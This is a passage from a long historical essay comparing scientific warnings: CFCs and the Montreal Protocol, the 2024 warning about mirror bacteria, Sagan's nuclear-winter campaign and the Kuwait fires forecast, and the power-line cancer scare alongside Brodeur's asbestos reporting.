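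In September 1976 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences largely confirmed the chemistry. It estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 percent, and advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements before regulating. Officials announced within weeks that they would act anyway. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted a ban.

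The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam or the solvents used to clean electronics. As these uses grew, world production climbed back towards its old level. The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984. Many Americans thought the ban had solved the problem, and anyone who followed the estimates might well have concluded in 1984 that the problem had never been serious.

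### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, to below 200. Satellite data confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent. NASA's software had been flagging the satellite readings as possible errors because they were so low.

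Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but they had expected a slow, slight loss in the upper stratosphere all over the world. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked in harmless compounds. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air that gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. The compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone in the cloud layer within weeks.

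Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten extra years. Research aircraft were still over Antarctica that month, collecting the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The American negotiators had avoided basing their case on a hole that scientists could not yet explain, so the treaty's official basis was the 1974 theory. But the hole had frightened people, and satellite maps of it appeared in newspapers and on television around the world.

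Industry had also changed its position. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies had already lost most of their aerosol business, and they preferred a treaty that also covered their European competitors over another law that covered only them. In 1988, after a large scientific review found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, by which point it required industrial countries to give up CFCs by 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

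By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the treaty. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

The United Nations assesses the ozone layer every four years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

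The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more air cold. NOAA (2026) reported that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000. A more serious concern is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research that found this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

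The preparedness paradox, in which a precaution looks unnecessary because it worked, applies less to the ozone treaty than to most precautions. The ozone hole appeared before governments limited CFCs worldwide, and scientists have since measured falling chlorine levels and the first signs of repair. In a 2009 simulation by a NASA team led by Paul Newman, CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

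### Why the two warnings ended differently

Molina and Rowland had the better evidence in 1974. Other chemists could measure each step of their argument separately, in a laboratory or from a balloon, and the steps held up even while estimates of the total ozone loss varied widely. Berg's committee had no such series of measurable steps. Someone would have had to show that an unknown bacterium could survive in the gut, compete with other microbes and infect a second person, and when researchers examined those steps, they found that the sequence did not hold.

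The United States banned CFCs in spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, but left them in refrigerators for much longer. The case for harm was equally strong for both uses, so the evidence does not explain the timing. People acted first where acting was easy. A company could replace a CFC spray with a pump, a roll-on stick or a can that used cheap hydrocarbon gas, and its customers hardly noticed, while no good replacement for the gas in a refrigerator was on sale. Biologists also found a partial substitute, a crippled bacterium that let them do most of the experiments they wanted.

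Visible damage mattered more for the treaty than for the American ban. Negotiations on CFCs had been slow before 1985, when the discovery of the ozone hole made it much harder for governments to argue that the danger was only a computer estimate. Gene splicing never produced a victim, so its critics had to keep describing an accident that hadn't happened. Each uneventful year weakened their case with the public and Congress, whether or not it showed that the research was safe.

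The two warnings also differed in who had to make sacrifices. The biologists who called for the moratorium were postponing their own work, which made them easy to believe and also let them decide when to end it. The chemists asked other people to give up a profitable product, and they faced organised opposition for more than a decade, until the largest producer saw a way to profit from the replacement.

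A writer excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project compares the Berg letter with the 2023 call for a pause in AI and observes that a fairly specific concern came to stand for much wider political and spiritual worries. That happened in Cambridge, where the hearings were partly about whether Harvard could do as it liked. It happened less with ozone, perhaps because the remedy was so specific.

### Mirror-image bacteria

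On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* that resembles the Berg letter more closely than any other warning since. It concerned mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

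The danger arises because living things recognise each other by shape. Immune cells detect bacteria with molecules that fit ordinary proteins and sugars, and enzymes that cut up an ordinary protein cannot grip its mirror image, much as a right-hand glove does not fit a left hand. A mirror bacterium in a wound might therefore multiply with little resistance. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep soil and sea bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. The mirror bacterium would be unable to use most food for the same reason, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary *E. coli* can already live on those alone. The scientists concluded that such an organism might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no obvious way to stop it.

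The signers thought it would take at least ten years to build a mirror cell. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, but they did not object to work on individual mirror molecules, which could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Several of the signers had wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped. Like the Berg signers, they gave up their own research, but they lost less because nobody could do the experiment yet.

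In February 2025 scientists discussed the warning about mirror life at Asilomar, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, from France's national research agency, describes how the international scientific community had taken up the subject. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said that year that nearly everyone agreed mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes Glass but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

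Scientists disagree about where to stop. Chemists have already made mirror versions of several enzymes. A working mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to assemble proteins, would make mirror drugs much cheaper and remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Some researchers want to stop before anyone builds one. Others, including Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, object that a whole cell is still very far away and that broad restrictions would block useful medicine.

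The general press took up the warning in 2026. Cara (2026) explained the dispute on the technology site Gizmodo in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, and Tsavalos (2026) wrote about an "Organism of the Apocalypse" on the Greek news site iefimerida. Life.ru (2026) reported that *The Economist* called in October for limits on the research before the technology arrives.

The warning about mirror bacteria will be harder to test than Berg's. NIH could feed altered *E. coli* to mice because a failure would have harmed only the mice, but nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. Scientists can still test parts of the argument without building one, for example by injecting mirror proteins into animals and measuring the immune response.

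## Nuclear winter in Parade magazine, 1983–1991

In the early 1980s the chemist Paul Crutzen was studying nuclear war as another threat to the ozone layer. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado realised that such a war would also set fire to cities, forests and oil fields. In 1982 they estimated that the smoke would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 percent. The next year the theory of nuclear winter, which built on their estimate, reached millions of American homes in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement.

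### How burning cities could cause a freeze

Burning cities give off smoke full of soot, which absorbs sunlight far better than ordinary dust. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low. But if a fire is hot enough to push soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, the soot can stay there for years. The sun then heats the soot and the air around it, while the ground below turns dark and cold.

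The astronomer Carl Sagan had seen a similar effect on Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971, dust covered the planet, and the spacecraft's instruments showed a warm upper atmosphere over an unusually cold surface. Sagan and two former students, James Pollack and Brian Toon, applied the idea that airborne dust can cool the surface to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and calculated cooling close to what had been measured. Richard Turco, who studied the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman joined them to work on nuclear war. People called the group TTAPS, after its members' initials, and Turco coined the term "nuclear winter".

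The group's one-dimensional computer model represented the atmosphere as a single column, in which light, heat and particles moved up and down but not sideways. The group assumed that an even cloud covered the whole Northern Hemisphere from the start, so the model had no gaps to let sunlight through and no sea winds to warm the land.

In the baseline case, the two sides exploded 10,400 warheads with a total force of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. The group estimated the smoke by multiplying the area burned by the weight of material burned per square kilometre and the share that became smoke. For city centres, 12,000 square kilometres, 100,000 tonnes per square kilometre and 1.1 percent gave about 13 million tonnes. The suburbs burned less intensely but over 230,000 square kilometres, and produced about 124 million tonnes. Smoke from the cities alone therefore exceeded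 the roughly 100 million tonnes that Sagan gave as the threshold for severe effects.

In this case the average temperature of land away from the coasts fell to −23°C within three weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months. A much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads with a total force of only 100 megatons exploded over cities, had almost the same result, freezing the land for two months.

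The 100-megaton result depended heavily on the inputs. *Nuclear Winter*, a critical 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, pointed out that the smaller war had a fiftieth of the baseline war's explosive force but about half as many explosions over cities. The group had also assumed that 3.3 percent of the material burned in city centres would become smoke, three times the baseline share. The case showed that the number of burning cities matters more than megatons, but it could not show that a war of that size would cause a freeze.

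### The order of publication

Sagan was the best-known scientist in the United States, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he was not a major contributor to the research. Three of his colleagues worked at a NASA laboratory whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. Sagan then became the theory's public face.

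In April 1983 almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That month, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli, for a campaign that cost $100,000. The firm's chairman later said the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had helped because reporters who could not reach the fighting needed something else to write about.

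*Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, published Sagan's article on 30 October. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine, while Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, reports 80 million readers. The conference opened in Washington on 31 October with 500 participants and 100 media representatives, and included a satellite discussion with scientists in Moscow. Sagan also wrote a long article for the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by diplomats and officials. The scientific paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

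Powell writes that the group avoided the normal channels of scientific review. That is too harsh, since outside scientists had examined the work in April and *Science* had accepted the paper. But the story peaked before the paper was published, so the public heard the group's conclusion before other researchers could check the assumptions behind it.

### What each audience learned

In his *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Sagan clearly explained the mechanism and the baseline result to general readers. He wrote that virtually all crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere would die, most survivors would starve, and human extinction was a real possibility. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, he drew similar conclusions but said much more about how the group had reached them.

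| Subject | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|
| Force of a typical warhead | 2 megatons | About 0.5 megatons |
| Sideways spread of smoke | The group worked out how particles spread "in longitude and latitude" | The model ignored it |
| Effect of that spread on the cold | In many cases, too small to make the consequences tolerable | Might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent |
| Size of war that would cause a nuclear winter | "Very low" threshold | Very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads |
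| What to do | Write to Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov | Cut arsenals by more than 90 percent |

The difference over the sideways spread of smoke is serious because *Parade* readers would have thought that the group had calculated it, when the main calculation had left it out. Sagan did tell them that the effects might be "more modest than we calculate", but he immediately added that past experience made further harm more likely. He told *Foreign Affairs* readers that better models might lower the baseline cooling from 40°C to 30°C, and that he had ignored this correction in the rest of the article to leave "a small margin of safety".

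Sagan began the *Foreign Affairs* article by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. Later in the article, he wrote that it is wise to contemplate the worst when its probability is not extremely small. The two principles are compatible because the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to prepare for. A government might reasonably cut its arsenal because of a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear winter, but a scientist who believes the chance is one in ten should not tell the public to expect a freeze.

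Sagan's evidence was incomplete by his own standard. He cited half a dozen calculations that had confirmed the result, including a rough three-dimensional simulation by Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow. But a climate calculation can only test what a given amount of smoke would do, and nobody had good measurements of how much smoke burning cities would produce or how high it would rise.

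Sagan gave a further reason for taking extinction seriously. He calculated that about 500 trillion people were yet to be born if the population stayed constant and humanity lasted ten million years. Extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Philosophers who write about existential risk now often use this kind of argument.

### The public and *The Day After*

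Three weeks after the *Parade* article, on 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. The film did not mention nuclear winter, and a group of Denver students who had been reading about the theory complained to their teacher that the film made nuclear war look too survivable.

Polls show little change in how much people worried after the article and the film appeared. The pollsters Yankelovich, Skelly & White asked the same question several times, so their results are easier to compare than most that Powell collected. In June 1983, 51 percent of respondents said they worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war. The figure had already risen to 59 percent in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60 percent in December, after both the article and the film.

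People's priorities changed more. In an early December poll, 18 percent named a concern related to nuclear war as the country's top priority, compared with an average of 9 percent for the year, while 52 percent named the economy. The film alone could explain the increased concern about nuclear war. The share of people who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53 percent in March 1982 to 63 percent in November 1985, which is consistent with what Sagan had told them but also with what they had seen on television.

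Powell argues that many people put the subject out of their minds because they could do little about it. In a 1981 poll, before the public had heard of nuclear winter, 47 percent of respondents said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried not to think about it. In 1946, people had told interviewers much the same about the atomic bomb. *Parade* offered to deliver readers' letters to the two leaders, but letters could do little to reduce the danger.

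### Congress and the Pentagon

Officials had to respond because the theory was directly relevant to military plans. Sagan had argued that a country launching a large first strike might destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back, because the smoke would drift over the attacker within days or weeks.

Sagan and the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, both put their cases to Congress. Teller supported Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars". He didn't deny that smoke could cool the climate, but argued that scientists knew too little to say how much. At congressional hearings on 11 and 12 July 1984, Defense Department officials also accepted that a nuclear winter was possible, and *The New York Times* ran the headline "Pentagon Aides Agree On a 'Nuclear Winter'".

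Congress required the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, did so in March 1985. He accepted that a nuclear war might seriously affect the climate, but stressed the uncertainty and concluded that the danger strengthened the case for the administration's existing policies, including missile defence. *Nature* summed up his answer as "yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'" The warning did not persuade the Pentagon to give up any weapons.

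Sagan had already answered the argument about missile defence in *Foreign Affairs*. Even optimistic experts thought at least 5 percent of attacking missiles would get through. Five percent of the two countries' roughly 18,000 strategic warheads was 900, which was within his range for causing a nuclear winter. He also rejected switching to small, accurate warheads that exploded underground and started few fires, because they would be ideal for a surprise attack, even though they would be safer for the climate.

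### Moscow, Reagan and Gorbachev

Soviet scientists helped to develop the theory, and the Soviet press publicised it. The theory suited the government, which was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe and against "Star Wars". But independent Soviet campaigners were less free than Americans to use it to press their own government to disarm. The authorities harassed a small unofficial peace group in Moscow and put one of its members, Vladimir Brodsky, on trial in 1985. Andropov also did not have to win an election, unlike Reagan, who received letters from readers who could vote.

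Several writers credit nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race. The best evidence concerns Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. According to Smithsonian magazine, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. In an interview in 2000, Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Both statements come from the man who made the decisions, but they date from after the first big agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He also had other strong reasons to want a treaty, such as the cost of the arms race to a weak economy.

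Reagan knew about the theory. In a February 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, he recalled that a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption had brought snow in summer, and asked what a whole nuclear war might do. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World, a public radio programme, that Gorbachev "embraced" nuclear winter while Reagan only "talked about it a little bit".

*The Day After* seems to have affected Reagan more. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell repeats a story that Reagan later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the arms agreements, but Meyer has called the story a myth. The diary entry records how Reagan felt but doesn't show that the film changed his policy. He had disliked relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation before 1983, and he continued to build up American forces after seeing the film.

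### The critics

Some of the strongest scientific criticism came from researchers who agreed that the danger was real. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model in which winds carried smoke around the globe. In *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1986, they described effects closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter. In their model, a summer war cooled the land by roughly 10 to 15°C on average, far less than the original model had suggested, and temperatures varied widely from place to place. They judged the chance of global apocalypse vanishingly low.

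The cooler summer that Thompson and Schneider predicted would still be a disaster for farming. Sagan had reported an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C alone would wipe out American wheat and maize, and Thompson and Schneider agreed that major harvest failures were possible, especially after a war in spring. Their work greatly weakened the claim that humanity might die out, but people in countries far from the fighting might still starve.

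Reason magazine challenged the assumptions in TTAPS. A patchy cloud lets in more sunlight than an even one, and a war that lasts for days or weeks spreads out the cooling. Smoke from the fires in Hamburg and Dresden in the Second World War had not risen above 10 kilometres, while TTAPS assumed that some plumes would reach 19. Water cycles through the atmosphere about once a week, so Teller doubted that smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for months. Some weapons experts thought TTAPS had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten.

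An error of that size would greatly change the result, because the light that gets through smoke falls exponentially as the smoke gets thicker. Suppose a cloud lets through 2 percent of sunlight. In the simplest calculation, half as much smoke would let through about 14 percent, and a tenth as much about 68 percent.

Some of Reason's criticisms were unsound. Hiroshima did have a firestorm, though the article said it had not. The article also complained that the group had ignored the oceans, although Sagan had told both sets of readers that coasts would be milder. Rain might remove less smoke than Teller expected, because warm, sooty air above cold ground is very stable and produces few storms. This effect, which the original model had left out, would have made the cold last longer.

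In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues replied that the many corrections since 1983 had largely cancelled out and the predicted effects had changed little. This is a fair description of the general danger, but it is harder to accept for the two results that had made the *Parade* article so frightening, the 100-megaton war and the freeze across half the world.

Other critics objected to the campaign itself. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. Sagan had thanked Rathjens for comments or discussions on the *Foreign Affairs* article. The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Seitz (1986) opened *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, in *The Wall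 Street Journal*, with Sagan's own sentence about standards of evidence and then declared the theory dead.

Sagan's supporters answered that many of his opponents had a stake in the debate. Teller's laboratory designed nuclear weapons, and in 1984 a few scientists who supported the "Star Wars" plan founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance any criticism of it. These interests explain some of the hostility, but Schneider and Thompson had no such motive, and their objections did the most to discredit the original numbers.

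### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. On the ABC programme *Nightline* he compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which cooled the world by about 1°C and caused a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. The physicist Fred Singer, a long-standing critic of the nuclear winter theory, replied that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon remove it.

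Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells in February, and crews did not put out the last of them until November. Under the smoke it was dark at midday and temperatures fell by several degrees. But most of the smoke stayed within a few kilometres of the ground, very little reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests did not suffer. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

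The fires were an imperfect test of nuclear winter. Each well was a separate fire that burned for months, while a nuclear attack could set many square kilometres of a city alight at once and create a much stronger updraught. But Sagan had applied similar reasoning to the wells, expecting the sun to heat the soot and lift it. The fires showed that black smoke does not always climb, so researchers needed separate evidence of how high it would rise over a burning city.

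This was also the first time the public could compare one of Sagan's smoke forecasts with the outcome. Critics have cited the forecast's failure ever since as a reason to dismiss nuclear winter altogether, although it is not evidence of how much smoke a burning city would make. It is hard to tell how much the forecast harmed research, because the Soviet Union collapsed that December. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes nearly two decades of reduced interest to the end of the Cold War and the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals.

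### Later models and the 2025 assessment

Atmospheric scientists, including Toon, returned to the subject with better models in 2007. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could put enough soot into the stratosphere to damage harvests around the world, even if the cooling was too mild to count as a nuclear winter. A war between the United States and Russia could still cool the planet as much as the last ice age had at its coldest, even though arsenals were far smaller than in 1983. In the new models, soot stayed in the air for years, much longer than in the original one.

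These results depend on how much soot the scientists put into the model, and at what height. Researchers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have argued since 2017 that less soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross points out that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly been on one side and those at weapons laboratories on the other. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. He may be right, but where scientists work is not evidence of how high smoke rises. Forest fires provide some evidence that it can rise a long way. In 2017 smoke from fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere and climbed for weeks as the sun heated it.

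Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and was not asked to consider radioactive fallout. It proposed that researchers study four cases: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, more than countries now have, and some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when firing about half is more likely.

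The National Academies committee found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the atmosphere, but know much less about the fires that would produce it. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, nobody has good maps of what would burn, and models of city fires cannot reliably predict how far the fires would spread or how high the smoke would rise. The committee concluded that these gaps, together with uncertainty about how a war would be fought and how societies would react, make it impossible to predict the precise effects of any particular war. It recommended that government agencies organise systematic comparisons of different models.

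According to Ross's summary of the literature, studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would substantially cool the world, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027, the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

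## Power lines, the year 2000 bug and nanotechnology, 1989–2004

Carl Sagan's forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires failed within months because most of the smoke stayed low. Three other warnings of the period predicted harm that did not come, for different reasons. Power lines did not cause an epidemic of cancer, because their magnetic fields do little or no harm. Computers kept working on 1 January 2000 largely because programmers had repaired the important ones. Self-replicating machines did not consume the planet, because nobody knew how to build them.

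### Wires and childhood leukaemia

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer, a psychologist, and Ed Leeper, a retired physicist, compared 344 Denver children who had died of cancer with 344 living children of the same ages. They had no record of the magnetic fields in the children's homes, so they classified the homes by the wires outside, using what epidemiologists call a wire code. A home less than 40 metres from thick primary wires, for example, counted as "high current", according to the National Academies. Children who lived near such wires were about twice as likely to have developed cancer.

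Most scientists thought the link so unlikely that they expected a second study, paid for by power companies, to find nothing, Time reported. The epidemiologist David Savitz ran the study. *Case-control study of childhood cancer and exposure to 60-Hz magnetic fields* covered all 356 children in the Denver area diagnosed with any cancer between 1976 and 1983. Savitz found healthy children for comparison by dialling random telephone numbers, and measured the fields indoors as well as coding the wires. The wire codes again predicted cancer, though less strongly than before, while the measured fields hardly predicted it.

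Paul Brodeur, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, brought these studies to the public in a three-part series on 12, 19 and 26 June 1989. He argued that fields from power lines and computer terminals were causing cancer, and that industry and government were hiding it. The series became a book, *Currents of Death*. In July 1990 he wrote about cancers among people living near an electrical substation on Meadow Street in Guilford, Connecticut. The state's health department found no cluster there.

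Studies like the two in Denver depend on finding healthy children who are typical of the area. Suppose the wires make no difference, and 30 of every 100 children live in high-current homes, whether or not they have leukaemia. High-current homes are often older and near busy roads. If families in them are less willing to take part, the researchers may find only 22 such homes among their 100 healthy children. The odds of living in a high-current home are then 30 to 70 for the sick children and 22 to 78 for the healthy ones. The first figure is about 1.5 times the second, so the wires appear to raise the risk of leukaemia modestly, when the difference comes only from families declining to take part.

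Physics also gave reason to doubt that power lines were harmful. The current in American homes alternates 60 times a second, and its fields carry far too little energy to break chemical bonds the way X-rays do. The magnetic field directly under a neighbourhood line is typically about 0.5 microtesla, a hundredth of the Earth's. The comparison is limited, though, because the Earth's field is steady and nobody knew which property of a field might affect health.

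Brodeur also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Jauchem (1992), in *Epidemiologic Studies of Electric and Magnetic Fields and Cancer*, checked claims in two of his 1990 articles against the original papers. Brodeur had reported four times the expected rate of brain cancer in children whose mothers used electric blankets early in pregnancy. That figure came from a subgroup of 39 people in a study of 439, and the figure for all childhood cancers and all of pregnancy was 1.3 times. He also wrote that electricians' children had 3.5 times the usual risk of nervous system tumours. In the study behind that figure, the risk was highest, at ten times, for the children of construction electricians, who work mostly on wiring with no current in it, so the researchers suspected chemicals.

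James Jauchem worked for the US Air Force, which ran a radar station on Cape Cod that Brodeur had also blamed for cancers. A reader might have discounted Jauchem's view for that reason, but anyone could look up the papers he quoted.

### A billion dollars a year

The public was already worried about power lines before Brodeur's articles, and a Houston jury had accepted evidence of a hazard in 1985. But CNN Money (1990) credited his writing with a major role in drawing attention to the subject, and in *Cancer and Power Lines* (1994) the Yale physicist William Bennett complained that the articles had led to a "new growth industry" of research. Residents' groups fought new lines, sometimes successfully. A survey by the Texas utility commission, cited in the Holmes Report's *Power Lines* (1994), found that electromagnetic fields were an issue in 201 challenges to projects around the country.

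In *Responding to the potential health effects of electric and magnetic fields*, published in October 1992, the policy analyst Keith Florig estimated that the cost exceeded $1 billion a year. Utilities were burying lines or putting them on taller poles, which could add up to 25 percent to the price of a line, and manufacturers were selling "low-field" computer screens and electric blankets at a premium. About a million homes stood near enough to a transmission line to have unusually high fields, and a 1 percent fall in the value of the property along these lines would come to about $1 billion. The estimate was rough, but the American Physical Society (1995) also put the costs in the billions.

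Florig thought Americans might reasonably pay up to $10 billion a year to prevent cancer deaths from the fields if there were between 100 and 1,000 a year, as the studies suggested. His stronger objection was that no one knew whether the precautions would work. Some laboratory effects appeared only within a narrow range of field strengths, so weakening a field might do nothing, or even make matters worse.

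Congress asked for an independent review, and a 16-member committee of the National Research Council spent three years on more than 500 studies. On 31 October 1996 it reported "no conclusive and consistent evidence" that household fields cause cancer, according to Physics Today's *Research Council Panel Tries to End Controversy Linking EMFs with Cancer* (1997). Cells in a dish responded only to fields at least 1,000 times as strong as those in homes, and nobody had found a way for weaker fields to cause cancer, the committee wrote in *Possible Health Effects of Exposure to Residential Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1997).

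The committee did not dismiss the Denver result, though. Across all the studies, children in homes with high wire codes had about 1.5 times the usual rate of leukaemia, and the committee thought that a poor choice of healthy children for comparison was unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yet fields measured inside the homes showed no such link. This would be surprising if the fields caused the disease, but researchers had taken the measurements after the children fell ill, and *Epidemiology*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, warns that too many measurements were missing to draw a firm conclusion. Three members issued their own statements, including Louis Slesin, the editor of the newsletter *Microwave News*, who called the fields a "prime suspect".

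Later studies with better measurements did find a link at the highest exposures. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the fields as possibly carcinogenic, its category for limited evidence. *Exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer* (Seomun, Lee and Park, 2021) combined 30 studies and found that the odds of childhood leukaemia were 1.72 times as high at 0.4 microtesla. Few homes have fields that strong. The World Health Organization calculated in 2007 that the fields would account for at most about 5 percent of childhood leukaemia worldwide, even if the link is causal.

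The European Union's scientific committee on health risks, SCHEER, reviewed the subject again in *Potential health effects of exposure to electromagnetic fields (EMF)* (2024). It rated the evidence on childhood leukaemia as weak overall, because animal experiments and research into a possible mechanism had added little to the studies of children. The combined risk estimate has also fallen, from about 2 in the mid-1990s to 1.44 in 2017, according to *Risk Factors for Childhood Leukemia*. Microwave News (2024) reported that IARC's advisers gave power-line fields no priority when they chose subjects for re-evaluation that year. A small effect on one rare disease therefore remains possible, but there is almost no support for the wide range of illnesses that Brodeur described.

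### The same writer on asbestos

Brodeur had been right before, about asbestos, which builders used everywhere as insulation. *The New Yorker* published his article on it, "The Magic Mineral", on 12 October 1968. The article drew on the work of the physician Irving Selikoff. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), Selikoff, Churg and Hammond had followed 632 insulation workers. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six to seven deaths expected at the rate for American men. Four had died of mesothelioma, a cancer so rare in people who have not breathed asbestos that a single case is suspicious.

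By February 1969 one asbestos company was circulating the article internally with proposals to control the dust in its plants. Brodeur wrote about asbestos again in the 1970s, by which time the federal government had begun to limit workers' exposure. Nobody now seriously disputes that asbestos kills, and the World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work.

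Brodeur's series on asbestos and power lines ran in the same magazine and told much the same story of sick people and a secretive industry. His record on asbestos was a good reason to believe him about power lines. Professional reviewers disagreed about his power-line books. Publishers Weekly's *Currents of Death* found his 1989 book convincing, while the reviewer of its 1993 sequel in the Los Angeles Times' *A Link Between Power Lines and Cancer?* (1993) was convinced only that Brodeur believed what he wrote.

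The critics were not reliable either. Jauchem ended his commentary with a list of other scares that he thought the press had distorted, including low-level exposure to asbestos. The people Brodeur accused could not reply in *The New Yorker* because it did not print readers' letters at the time, according to a review published by the engineering society IEEE (2024).

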